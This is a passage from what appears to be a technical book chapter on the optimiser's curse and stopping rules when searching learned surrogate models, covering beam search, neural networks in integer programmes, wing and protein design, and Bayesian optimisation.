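The 2019 result comes from networks that could only translate. Yoshida and colleagues later ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model more than 20 times the size of their translation model, with 1,000 instructions as prompts. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. Tuning on full responses reduced this to 16% in Alpaca and 7.7% in Guanaco, two versions of the model made by other researchers, though some of their non-empty optima had other faults, such as repeating part of the prompt.

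All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Recent work mostly uses narrow beams, and these often help. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports consistently better translations from a beam of width 5 than from random sampling. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) finds that widening the beam to 7 improved results for roughly half of the languages it tested. Wu and colleagues did not try exact search or very wide beams. These results do not show whether the global optimum of a current model is still often an empty sentence.

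Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used beam search on reasoning problems, where each step is a paragraph instead of a token. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. When the model's own probabilities ranked the steps, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the other two models' accuracy by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The standard errors were as large as 3.4 points, so the evidence for a decline is weak. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps ranked them instead, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

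They also derive a limit on the useful number of candidates,

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in quality between right and wrong candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the limit is about 16. But the derivation assumes one right candidate among *n* and normal errors of equal size. A random choice from such a pool is right once in *n* times, and the highest-scoring candidate is right more often than that. The formula therefore shows roughly when some wrong candidate will tend to outscore the right one, and not when search becomes worse than no search. A real decline would need another cause, such as a systematic preference for predictable but wrong steps.

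### What stopped the search

Stahlberg and Byrne did not use an uncertainty estimate to stop either search. Their exact search ended when no remaining branch could beat the best translation found so far, and beam search ended when its top candidate was complete. Translation supports Lombardi and Milano's claim that the global optimum can be detrimental. In practice, people prevent this harm by limiting the beam width, which they choose by comparing outputs with human translations, not by using the model's uncertainty.

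Disagreement within an ensemble might not have revealed the problem. All four of Stahlberg and Byrne's networks often ranked the empty output first, so an ensemble of them could agree on it. In Yoshida and colleagues' example, a perfect model with no epistemic uncertainty would still rank a bad text first. A more promising signal is how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. This spread reflects the variety of acceptable answers, which more data would not reduce. LLaMA's optimum was usually empty, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer.

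Dalal and colleagues come closest to a stopping signal. In 44% of 2,770 selections in one subject, the scores of the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1. They suggest that small margins in a trial run are a reason not to widen the beam, but they did not test this as a stopping rule.

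## Neural networks inside integer programmes

Finding the global optimum of a translation model took a purpose-built search, but standard software can do this for many other neural networks. The software solves *integer programmes*, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers.

### How a neuron becomes a set of constraints

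The method suits *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), the common type of neuron described in the first chapter. Fang and Serra give an example network in which one neuron outputs max(0, x − 0.7), where the input x lies between 0 and 1. Let g be x − 0.7, let h be the neuron's output, and let s be the amount by which g falls below zero. One more variable, z, is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four constraints describe the neuron:

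- g = x − 0.7
- g = h − s
- 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.3z
- 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.7(1 − z)

The largest values h and s can reach are 0.3 and 0.7. If x is 0.9, then g is 0.2. Setting z to 1 forces s to be 0, so h is 0.2, which is the correct output. Setting z to 0 would force h to be 0 and s to be −0.2, which the last constraint forbids. If x is 0.4, the constraints force both z and the output to be 0. The constraints therefore allow only the correct output. The next layer takes h as an input, and the network's final prediction becomes part of the objective or of a constraint.

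The solver then uses *branch-and-bound*. It first lets every z take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on the prediction. Next it picks one z, solves the problem with that z fixed at 0 and again at 1, and repeats this with other z variables. It drops any branch whose limit is no better than the best complete solution so far. The *gap* is the difference between that solution's prediction and the highest limit among the remaining branches. When the gap reaches zero, the solver has proved that the solution is the global optimum.

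Fractional values can make the limits very loose. If the constraint allowed outputs of up to 1,000 instead of 0.3, an output of 1 would need a z of only 0.001, so the solution to the easy problem would barely indicate whether the neuron was on or off. In the worst case, the solver must check 2ᴺ on/off patterns for a network with N neurons, but many of these are geometrically impossible if the network has few inputs. For example, five neurons in one layer have 32 conceivable patterns, but at most 16 can occur with two inputs.

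### What happens to the optimum as networks grow

Fang and Serra tested the method on an invented marketing problem in which a firm divides a budget of 500 among eight advertising channels and chooses one of five social media platforms. They wrote a formula for the resulting sales, generated 10,000 slightly noisy observations from it, and trained 1,900 networks that differed in size, random start and *pruning* (the removal of small weights after training). For each network, the solver chose the plan with the highest predicted sales, and they used the formula to calculate that plan's true sales. The plan's predicted sales minus its true sales is the *optimisation bias*, a term from a 2017 article by Lombardi and colleagues. It is the same quantity as the disappointment in the optimiser's curse.

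Fang and Serra looked most closely at the networks that predicted best for their size. As these networks grew, the true value of the chosen plan tended to rise and the bias tended to shrink. The bias was usually positive, and the predicted optimum slowly fell towards the true value. A real firm would know only the predicted optimum, so Fang and Serra suggest using its decline to guess whether a larger network would still help. Solving time rose steadily with size, but the true value hardly changed among the largest of these networks.

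The largest networks had almost ten times as many weights as any of the best-for-size networks, yet predicted no better than small ones. Low error on held-out data was a good but incomplete guide to the true value of the plan. The correlation between the logarithm of the error and the true value was −0.95 for the best-for-size networks and −0.79 for all the networks compared.

These results come from favourable data, because the observations cover the full range of every channel and contain almost no noise. However, the observations are sparse near the best plan. According to the formula, that plan spends about 26 on the first social media platform, and spending more than 60 there adds nothing to sales. Only about 4% of the random observations use that platform and spend less than 60 on it. The experiment varied the surrogate but not the amount of search. Every run had a target gap of 1%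 and a limit of 1,000 seconds, so the results do not show whether stopping sooner would have produced a better plan.

### Keeping the solver near the data

The global optimum of a poorer surrogate can be a very bad choice. Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks on noisy samples from each of seven standard test functions. The table gives the average true value of three choices, where lower is better. The true minimum is −6.55 for Peaks and 0 for the others.

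| Function | Network's optimum, unconstrained | Network's optimum with the best trust region | Best point in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 2,384 | 9 | 2 |
| Peaks | −6.30 | −6.32 | −4.95 |
| Griewank | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Powell | 9,026 | 107 | 110 |
| Quintic | 5,069 | 81 | 236 |
| Qing | 2,226 | 48 | 54 |
| Rastrigin | 238 | 121 | 63 |

On six of the seven functions, the unconstrained optimum was worse than the best point the user already had, so using the optimiser was harmful and not just disappointing. The trust region reversed this result on four of the six.

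The noise had the same variance as the true values, so even a perfect model would have had an R² of only about 0.5, and the networks reached at most 0.44. But low accuracy does not fully explain the networks' poor optima. On Quintic, random forests had almost the same R² as the networks (0.39 against 0.38), yet the true value at their unconstrained optimum averaged 196, compared with 5,069 for the networks. A likely reason is that a network can extend a downward slope indefinitely, while a forest averages outcomes from the data and so cannot predict a value below the lowest of them.

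The best trust region used an *isolation forest*, a method for detecting outliers. It works as follows:

1. Take a random subsample of the training data and split it with a random question about one input, such as "Is the acidity at most 0.8?"
2. Split each part again with new random questions, which produces a tree. Points that are unlike the rest end up alone after few questions, and typical points take many.
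3. Build many such trees and choose a minimum number of questions. Shi and colleagues used roughly half the average for the training points.
4. Give the solver one yes-or-no variable for each endpoint of each tree. It must choose exactly one endpoint per tree, and it may not choose one that takes too few questions to reach.
5. Require the candidate to satisfy all the answers that lead to the chosen endpoints.

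A candidate is therefore allowed only if no tree classifies it as an outlier. In the winemaking example, a wine with high acidity and high pH would probably be excluded, because two or three questions can separate it from all real wines.

This region performed best in the first chapter, closing 73% of the gap to the true optimum. Compared with no constraint, it improved the true result in 194 of 210 problems and worsened it in 15. A boundary learned by a support vector machine closed up to 64% of the gap, and a limit on the distance to the nearest training point closed 58%. A limit on the distance from the centre of the data, adjusted for correlations between inputs, closed 46%. The weakest method, which kept candidates near the main directions in which the data vary, closed only 21%. It improved the result in 95 problems and worsened it in 74. The support vector boundary was slow. With linear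 regression on a function of four variables, the exact version used nearly the full hour allowed in all ten problems and proved optimality in two.

Shi and colleagues repeated the test after removing the data around each true optimum, which partly answers the objection that they had centred the data there. With neural networks, the isolation forest's solutions were now better than the best training point on six of the seven functions. But data still surrounded the removed region, so this does not show what happens when the best designs lie beyond the data. The networks also had at most ten neurons per layer, so the ranking of methods may not hold for larger ones. The comparison is from 2022, and Fang and Serra mention a newer variant that restricts inputs and outputs together.

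### Using several networks

Another way to reduce the effect of errors is to optimise the average prediction of several networks. In *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks*, Wang, Lozano and colleagues (2021) trained each network on a different resample of the data, then gave the solver a separate set of constraints for each network, with the same inputs for all of them. On four test functions, they report better and more consistent solutions than with single networks. Five networks need five times as many on/off variables as one, and much of the paper is about speeding up the solver.

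Averaging the networks' scores reduces errors that differ between networks, but it ignores how much the networks disagree. If five networks score one candidate at 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30, its average is 14, and it beats a candidate that all five score at 13. Ranking by a low quantile, such as the 30th percentile, would favour the second candidate, because that percentile is 10 for the first and 13 for the second.

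*Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (Maragno, Caserta and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of score on a problem at Amazon. The company wants some of its warehouses to supply others with spare parts, so it has to divide 246 sites into groups and choose a central site for each. A detailed inventory model can calculate the savings from a group, but one calculation takes between ten minutes and 24 hours. The team ran it on 3,513 groups and trained five networks to predict the results. A heuristic search then modified the groups step by step, and an integer programme selected the best combination from all the groups the search had visited. The programme used only the networks' scores and did not embed the networks themselves. Finally, the inventory model calculated the true savings of the selected groups.

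The baseline was the best combination of the 3,513 groups with known savings. Over six runs each, searches guided by the average saved 25.4% more than the baseline and searches guided by the 30th percentile saved 30.5% more, with standard deviations of about two percentage points. With boosted decision trees instead of neural networks, the figures were 17.4% and 21.9%. The networks overestimated the savings from 68% of the groups selected under average scoring, compared with 28% under the 30th percentile. The errors under average scoring meant that savings were lower than predicted, but they were still well above the baseline.

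The team also calculated the true savings for 300 new groups that the search had visited, and compared them with both kinds of score.

| Groups visited by the search | Average score: mean error (share overrated) | 30th percentile: mean error (share overrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | +0.4% (48%) | −1.8% (31%) |
| From the top 20% by score | +4.7% (63%) | −2.6% (27%) |
| From the top 5% by score | +9.8% (78%) | −3.1% (24%) |

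The average was almost unbiased on random groups but badly biased on the groups an optimiser tends to select. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the two kinds of score had almost the same R² on held-out data (0.955 and 0.954).

For normally distributed predictions, the 30th percentile lies about half a standard deviation below the mean, so this rule resembles an uncertainty penalty with a λ of 0.5. Reducing every score by the same percentage would not change which combination is best, so the benefit must come from larger reductions for the groups on which the networks disagree. Maragno and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive evidence from one case and report results for only one quantile.

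They also tested directly whether more search helps. With the 30th percentile as the score, the heuristic search alone saved 27.4% more than the baseline. Adding the integer programme, which found the exact optimum among the visited groups, raised this to 30.5%, so exact search over the surrogate's scores improved the true result in this case. They do not give a matching figure for the average score, where the same step might have helped less.

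A solver could also apply cautious scoring to embedded networks. To maximise the lowest of five networks' predictions, one adds a variable t, requires it to be no higher than any of the five, and maximises t. This needs no on/off variables beyond those for the neurons. Maximising the second-lowest prediction instead, which is close to using the 30th percentile, takes one more on/off variable per network.

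### The case for finding the optimum faster

Much research on embedded networks aims to reach the surrogate's optimum sooner. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) avoids the on/off variables for neurons. Any ReLU network equals one convex (bowl-shaped) function minus another. To minimise a prediction, the method keeps the first function and replaces the second with a linear approximation at the current solution. It solves the much easier problem that results, moves to the new solution and repeats. The method is a heuristic, so it can stop at a local optimum.

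One of their tests has 16 yes-or-no decisions and a network that predicts the later costs in each of 4,913 scenarios. The new method reached the global optimum of the surrogate in a median of 19 seconds, against 96 seconds for Gurobi ML, a commercial tool. Two other exact formulations were still 4.8% short of the optimum after three minutes. Another test maximises the number of water samples that a classifier predicts to be drinkable after treatment. With 800 samples, one exact formulation needs about 89,000 on/off variables for the neurons. These scores are a fair measure of a solver, but a treatment would also count as a success if the classifier wrongly predicted that it made the water drinkable.

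There are good reasons to want the exact optimum even so. Let x be the solution that the solver returns and b the candidate that is truly best. The true value lost by choosing x is

f(b) − f(x) = [m(x) − f(x)] + [f(b) − m(b)] + [m(b) − m(x)].

The first term is the amount by which the surrogate overrates x, and the second is the amount by which it underrates b. The third is the shortfall in search, which cannot exceed the solver's gap. With a proof of optimality, it is zero or negative, so any loss must come from the surrogate. Stahlberg and Byrne could attribute the empty sentences to their translation models because they had such a proof. After a heuristic search, a poor result could come from either the surrogate or the search, and the user would not know whether to collect more data or buy more computing time.

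A thorough search is worthwhile when the surrogate is accurate, because the first two terms of the formula are then small and the search shortfall makes up most of the loss. Fang and Serra's larger networks come close to this case.

### Stopping when the gap is smaller than the error

None of these studies used the surrogate's uncertainty to decide when to stop branch-and-bound. Fang and Serra, Shi and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all set time limits, and Fang and Serra also set a fixed gap. But the formula could be the basis for a rule like the one Lombardi and Milano had in mind. If the surrogate is never wrong by more than ε and the remaining gap is δ, the loss is at most 2ε + δ, and more search can reduce only δ. A user could therefore stop once δ falls below some fraction of the surrogate's likely error.

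In the marketing problem, the best plan has true sales of about 3,400, so a gap of 1% is about 34. Some of the networks had a mean squared error above 30,000, so their typical error was above 170. For those networks, a rule that stopped the search when the gap matched the typical error would have stopped at a gap of about 5%. For a network with a typical error of 10, the same rule would have required a gap of 0.3%, which is stricter than the gap Fang and Serra used.

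The error estimate should come from true evaluations of high-scoring candidates, or from an ensemble checked against those evaluations, because errors on random candidates can be much smaller, as they were at Amazon. Loose limits can make the rule stop the search later than necessary, because a solver may find the optimum early and then spend hours proving that it is optimal, while the gap overstates how much there is left to gain.

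Like any stopping rule, this one would prevent harm only if the solver's later solutions were worse in reality than its earlier ones. Fang and Serra's set-up could test this, because the formula gives the true value of every improved solution the solver finds. The closest existing evidence comes from the integer programme at Amazon, where the last step of optimisation increased the savings.

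## Designing wings, proteins and materials with learned scores

Lombardi and Milano made a partial exception for problems with an accurate but slow model, because the user can run that model on whatever the search returns. Wing design is one such problem. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well several search methods use such a check. In their benchmark, 38 variables set a wing's profile and its outline seen from above. The goal is a high ratio of lift to drag, combined over three speeds a little below the speed of sound. A learned model called AeroTransformer predicts this ratio in about a second. The slow model is a simulation of the airflow, which averaged about 30 processor-core hours per wing. Each run of a search method could use up to 4,096 predictions and 32 simulations.

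### Wings that the simulator could not score

A simulation can end without a score. The software first divides the air around the wing into a mesh of small cells, and it may crash while building the mesh or reject the result. If it accepts the mesh, the airflow calculation may still run out of time or stop with an error. Of the 6,629 simulations that Yang and colleagues requested, 4,009 produced no score. AeroTransformer learned only from successful simulations, but it predicts a ratio for every wing, including those that the simulator cannot score.

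The main comparison is between three versions of CMA-ES. This heuristic draws batches of designs from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution to favour the best designs.

- The surrogate-only version uses all its predictions first, then simulates the 32 wings with the highest predicted ratios.
- The reranking version runs the same search and keeps the 64 best wings, but uses each simulation result to choose which of them to simulate next.
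- The feedback version simulates one wing after every 128 predictions, and the results change which wings it generates.

Each version ends by recommending the best wing that received a score, or an untested wing if none did. The table shows how many of the ten runs recommended a valid wing, meaning one the simulator could score, with the mean lift-to-drag ratio of the valid wings in brackets. Load is the lift the wing has to produce. The last row gives results for the same kind of feedback combined with differential evolution, a heuristic that builds new designs from the differences between existing ones.

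| Method | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| Reranking | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| Feedback | 6 (16.76) | 10 (33.04) | 10 (31.64) |
| Feedback, differential evolution | 10 (17.52) | 10 (31.09) | 10 (27.05) |

Simulating more wings from a finished search hardly helped. At nominal load, the surrogate's first choice was valid in 3 of 10 runs, and simulating 32 wings per run raised this to 4. In those four runs, 83 of the 128 simulated wings received a score, compared with none of the 192 in the other six. A search on the surrogate seems to end among similar wings that fail together, and reranking could not find better ones because it only chose among wings the search had already found.

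At nominal and high load, the valid wings from the surrogate-only search were slightly better on average than those from the feedback version, but these averages leave out the failed runs. Each method also had only ten runs at each load, so a result of 4 in 10 has a 95% interval from 12% to 74%. Averaged over the three loads, feedback raised the share of valid recommendations by 57 percentage points, with an interval from 37 to 77. Yang and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because their original plan treated high load separately.

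A failed simulation does not prove that a wing is infeasible. Yang and colleagues repeated the meshing for 1,913 failed wings with the original published script, and 1,912 failed again. When they built the mesh with 129 layers instead of 81, 605 of the wings passed. In the study of non-agent methods, time limits caused 31% of the failures, and faster hardware might have prevented these. The surrogate-only search may therefore have found some good wings that this simulator could not score. Even so, in 21 of 30 runs it produced no wing with confirmed performance.

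### What the feedback changed

The feedback versions rank a wing *x* by

log p(x) + log s(x) + d(x) + ½σ(x) + 0.1 H(x).

Here *s* is AeroTransformer's prediction and *p* is the estimated probability that the simulation will succeed. The correction *d* comes from the gaps between earlier predictions and simulations, and σ is its uncertainty. *H* is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The first three terms add up to the logarithm of the expected score if a failure counts as zero, so a wing with a 50% chance of failure needs twice the corrected ratio to match a wing that is certain to succeed. The last two terms reward uncertainty, which suits a search that can still take measurements.

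AeroTransformer could also overestimate the performance of wings it did score. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser's curse, with errors growing as designs move further from the known wings. They also gave the task to AI agents. In one low-load run, an agent's second wing had a predicted ratio of 18.30 but a simulated ratio of 16.04. Its third wing had a higher predicted ratio, 19.08, but a lower simulated ratio, 15.74.

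In a run at nominal load, two wings with predicted scores of 32.76 and 35.70 actually scored 32.06 and 33.15. The agent then lowered each prediction in proportion to the wing's distance from the nearest known wing, and its next two wings both scored 33.40. However, two observations are weak evidence for how large the penalty should be, and in another run three successive predictions were within 0.5% of the simulated scores.

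These experiments do not isolate the effect of searching the surrogate for longer, but comparing the surrogate-only version with the feedback version before its first simulation comes close. At that point the feedback version had used only a small part of its predictions, while the surrogate-only version had used all of them. At nominal load, both searches recommended a valid wing in 3 of 10 runs, but the longer search found much better ones, with a mean ratio of 33.2 compared with 23.6. At high load, the longer search recommended a valid wing in 4 runs and the shorter search in 7, with ratios of 32.0 and 16.7 respectively. At low load, the longer search never recommended a valid wing, while the shorter search did in 3 runs. Stopping early would therefore have hurt at nominal load and helped at low load. The length of the search may not explain the whole difference, because the feedback version's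 ranking already included an estimated chance of success.

### Failure predictors on an optimiser's own designs

A rule that stopped the search before it reached wings that could not be scored would need to predict failure. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 designs with known outcomes. They measured each classifier by its *AUC*, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

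In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.71. Yang and colleagues then applied the classifiers to 3,840 wings that the optimisers had proposed. At low load, the AUC fell to 0.41–0.52, no better than guessing. At nominal and high load it was 0.51–0.75, so some classifiers remained useful.

A stopping rule would use the classifier only on wings that an optimiser proposes, so the second test is the relevant one. With an AUC near 0.5, the rule would stop the search at good wings about as often as at bad ones. The AUC was also low, at 0.52 to 0.63, when Yang and colleagues trained the classifiers on the central 85% of the designs and tested them on the most extreme 15%. That test can give some warning of the problem from past data, without new simulations.

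The feedback versions also estimated the probability of success with a simple classifier, but fitted it to 62 earlier simulations and the results of the current run. At nominal load, 77% of the wings that the feedback version simulated received a score, compared with 26% for the surrogate-only version. This compares whole search methods, not just the classifiers, but it suggests that a few dozen results from the region the search has reached can be more useful than thousands from elsewhere. Low load was the exception, where only 14 of 320 simulated wings received a score with CMA-ES and feedback. Differential evolution got scores for 93 with the same kind of classifier, so the way a method generates designs also mattered.

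### Climbing a surrogate with no new measurements

Many designers have only a fixed data set. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) defines their task as finding an approximate maximum of the true objective without further interaction with it. The usual method is gradient ascent, the small-step heuristic from the first chapter.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. The true score of a design *x* is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. All the data lie between 0 and 0.5, and the surrogate is the best-fitting straight line, about 1.5x + 0.04. Its error on the data is at most about 0.04. The ascent starts from the best design in the data, x = 0.5, and adds 0.15 to *x* at each step.

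| Steps | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2.37 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.04 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 12.04 | −48.00 |

The design is best after three steps, and by the seventh it is worse than the starting design. The predictions don't show this, because they rise by the same amount at every step. The user could find the right number of steps by trial with true scores, but doesn't have them. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing inductors for computer chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target according to an accurate-looking surrogate but misses it in simulation.

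### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed how the surrogate learns, so that climbing it does less damage. During training, they repeatedly take designs from the data and climb the current surrogate for 50 steps from each. The surrogate *m* then learns by minimising

α × (average of m over the climbed designs − average of m over the data) + ½ × (average squared error on the data).

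The second part is ordinary training. The first part lowers predictions for the designs that an optimiser would find, and raises predictions for the data so that they do not become too low everywhere. In the straight-line example, the climbed designs lie to the right of the data, so the extra term makes the line less steep. The surrogate can still overestimate the climbed designs if α is too small, and the optimiser never leaves the data if α is too large. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically to limit how far the average prediction for the climbed designs can exceed the average for the data.

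After training, they start from the best design in the data, climb for 50 steps and return the last design. They chose 50 because the surrogate was trained to score designs within that distance conservatively, so the stopping rule is set in advance. They prove that, with a large enough α and some assumptions about the network and the true objective, the average prediction over such designs does not exceed their average true value, although the surrogate could still overrate a particular design.

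The tests used seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of design problems with fixed data sets. Each method proposed 128 designs and was judged by the highest true score among them. The table compares the best design in the data with three kinds of gradient ascent on ordinary surrogates. The ensemble columns show ascent on the average prediction of several networks and on their lowest prediction. Higher scores are better.

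| Task | Best in data | One network | Ensemble average | Ensemble minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a simulated ant robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.445 | 0.479 |
| Body of a simulated D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.889 |
| Controller of a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.586 | 1.391 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.506 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
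| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| RNA-related sequence (5′UTR) | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.696 |

On the ant robot, even the best of 128 designs from ordinary ascent was much worse than one the user already had. The result on the D'Kitty robot was also worse, but the difference was within the variation between trials. On the other five tasks, ordinary ascent did better than the data, although its advantage on the hopping robot was small and unreliable. Ordinary ascent on an unprotected surrogate is therefore not always harmful. However, scoring the best of 128 designs favours the method, because a user who can make only one can't test them all to find the best.

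The "true" scores for the superconductor, the fluorescent protein and the 5′UTR sequence came from another learned model, so a design could score well by exploiting errors that both models share. The clear failure on the ant robot task was measured with exact scores.

Conservative objective models were the only method to improve on the data in all seven tasks. On a common scale, their average score across the tasks was 0.985, against 0.852 for the ensemble average, the second-best method. On the DNA task, however, they scored 0.945, which was lower than ordinary ascent. When Trabucco and colleagues plotted the true score after every step, the conservative designs stayed at a high score, while ordinary ascent was more sensitive to the number of steps. A user would not have the true scores needed to make this plot, so a method that still works when the number of steps is badly chosen has a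 practical advantage.

Taking the ensemble's lowest prediction accounts for uncertainty by avoiding designs on which the networks disagree, but it did only about as well as taking the average. At Amazon, by contrast, a cautious score clearly beat the average. On the ant robot, both ensembles did better than a single network, but neither matched the best design in the data.

### Attempts since 2025 to make the climb safer

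Kim and colleagues divide the field into work on more reliable surrogates and work on generative models, which learn what realistic designs look like. They list uncertainty estimation for surrogates among the areas that need more research. Neither branch focuses on when to stop the ascent.

*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) limits how much the surrogate's predictions change when its weights change slightly. The method assumes that a small change to the weights would make the surrogate match the true objective. If changes of that size hardly affect the predictions, the surrogate must already be close to the truth. This argument does not apply to the straight-line example, because no straight line matches the curve. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) also provides a term based on the surrogate's sensitivity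 that can be added to existing methods. Both approaches act during training, so the number of optimisation steps remains a separate choice.

*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used gradient ascent on a surrogate model to design DNA that controls gene activity. The surrogate's predictions kept rising, and a gap opened between them and the reference model that supplied the final scores, but the ascent still produced good designs. The paper suggests that this may be due to the natural distribution of such sequences or the way the data were split. A growing gap alone would therefore be a poor reason to stop.

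A simple uncertainty-based rule is to stop when an ensemble's penalised score, m(x) − λσ(x), no longer rises. The comparison on Design-Bench gives little reason for confidence in this rule, since favouring agreement among the models added little to simply averaging their predictions. But that comparison varied the score, not the stopping time, so it does not settle how the rule would perform.

### Prediction intervals for proteins that the model chose

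Some searches over learned protein scores have succeeded in the laboratory. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which simple linear models led to enzymes that were more efficient or more heat-stable than those in the training data. The paper examines how far an engineer can trust a model's prediction for a protein selected using that model.

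*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into an interval for a new prediction. To decide whether a value *y* belongs in the interval, the method does the following:

1. Add the new protein to the data as if its true score were *y*.
2. For each protein in the enlarged data set, train the model on all the others and record its error on that protein.
3. Keep *y* if the new protein's error is not among the largest 10%.

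If the new protein comes from the same source as the data, the interval contains its true score at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model and any amount of data. But a designed protein does not come from the same source, because it was selected for its high predicted score. Ma and Zhao found that a bound ignoring this selection can fail on nearly all top-ranked candidates.

Fannjiang and colleagues correct for the selection by weighting the errors. The weight of a protein is proportional to

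(probability that the design method would choose it) / (probability that it would appear in the training data).

The design method depends on the data, so the numerator is recalculated for each protein using the model trained on all the others. Step 3 then compares the new protein's error with the weighted errors. The interval again contains the true score at least 90% of the time, even though the protein was chosen using the model.

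The guarantee requires that the training proteins be independent draws from one distribution, and that the user know or be able to estimate both that distribution and the one the design method produces. This is realistic when a laboratory makes random changes to a known protein, but much less so for results collected from many sources. The relation between a protein and its score must also stay the same, and the design method may choose only proteins that could have appeared in the training data. The 90% is an average over repeated data sets and designs, so it does not apply to each individual protein.

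The drawback is that the intervals are wide for the designs an optimiser is most likely to select. Because of the weighting, the interval for *y* has no upper limit once the new protein carries more than 10% of the total weight. With 96 training proteins of average weight, this happens when the design method is about 11 times as likely to choose the protein as the training process was to produce it. With 384 training proteins, it must be about 43 times as likely.

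Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a data set that covers every combination of 13 differences between two fluorescent proteins, or 8,192 proteins in all. They trained a linear model on 96, 192 or 384 of them. The design method then picked a protein at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × predicted brightness).

Here λ controls how strongly the search favours high predictions. At λ = 0, the model's predictions have no effect on the search. If one protein's predicted brightness is half a unit higher than another's, the method is 2.7 times as likely to choose it at λ = 2 and 20 times as likely at λ = 6. As λ grows, the method approaches exact search.

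Exact search would always return the protein with the highest prediction. Random sampling produces each of the 8,192 proteins with a probability of 1 in 8,192, so the ratio for the chosen protein would be 8,192. The training proteins would usually have a weight of zero, because exact search on the retrained models would not return them. The interval would then include every possible score, so the guarantee would still hold, but the engineer would learn nothing from it about the global optimum.

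Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to choose settings such as λ. An engineer could increase λ as long as the intervals stay narrow enough to be useful. This is close to the rule Lombardi and Milano had in mind, but it limits how strongly the search favours high predictions rather than how long it runs. However, choosing λ after looking at the intervals is a further selection based on the same data. The guarantee would cover that choice only if the weights accounted for it as part of the design method.

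## Stopping rules in Bayesian optimisation

A designer who can test new candidates during the search, as in the wing experiments with feedback, can correct the surrogate where it goes wrong. *Bayesian optimisation* is a common method for such problems when each test is slow or expensive. It runs in a loop:

1. Measure the true objective at a few candidates and fit a surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, to the results.
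2. Pick the candidate with the highest value of an *acquisition function*, a formula that combines the surrogate's mean and uncertainty.
3. Measure the true objective at that candidate.
4. Refit the surrogate and return to step 2, unless a stopping rule ends the search.

Users mostly decide in advance when to stop. For example, *mlr3mbo* (2026), a package for the programming language R, lets them stop after a set number of measurements, after a set time, or when the latest improvement falls below a chosen threshold. The user can then take the best candidate measured or the one with the best predicted mean. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that the predicted mean may be the better guide when measurements are noisy or sparse, but the candidate with the best prediction may be untested.

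A Gaussian process's uncertainty about a candidate depends on how strongly the model assumes the candidate's value is correlated with the measured values. Suppose the model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and one exact measurement gives 2. If the model assumes a correlation of ρ between a candidate's value and the measured one, the candidate's new mean is 2ρ and its new standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). A nearby candidate with a correlation of 0.8 gets a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A distant one with a correlation of 0.1 gets 0.2 and 0.99, so the measurement has hardly affected it.

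The *length scale* controls how fast the correlation falls with distance. In a common version of the model, doubling the length scale raises the nearby candidate's correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 and cuts its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.32. A model with too long a length scale is therefore too smooth and underestimates the uncertainty at unmeasured points.

### Optimism with and without a measurement

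Suppose candidate A has a predicted value of 8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and candidate B has 7 with a standard deviation of 2. A popular acquisition function, the *upper confidence bound*, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of 1, A scores 8.2 and B scores 9, so the optimiser measures B. The user takes B if it turns out to be worth more than 8 and goes back to A otherwise. If the model is right, the user gets 8.4 on average. The gain of 0.4 over A's predicted value is B's *expected improvement*, and it requires one measurement.

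If the user must choose without measuring, the same score still ranks B higher, although B is worth 7 on average and has a 69% chance of being worth less than 8. Designers with a fixed data set therefore do better to penalise uncertainty. Optimism can also correct the errors that Lombardi and Milano thought a solver would leave in place, because it may lead the optimiser to measure a good candidate that the surrogate underrates.

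### Stopping when the remaining regret is below the noise

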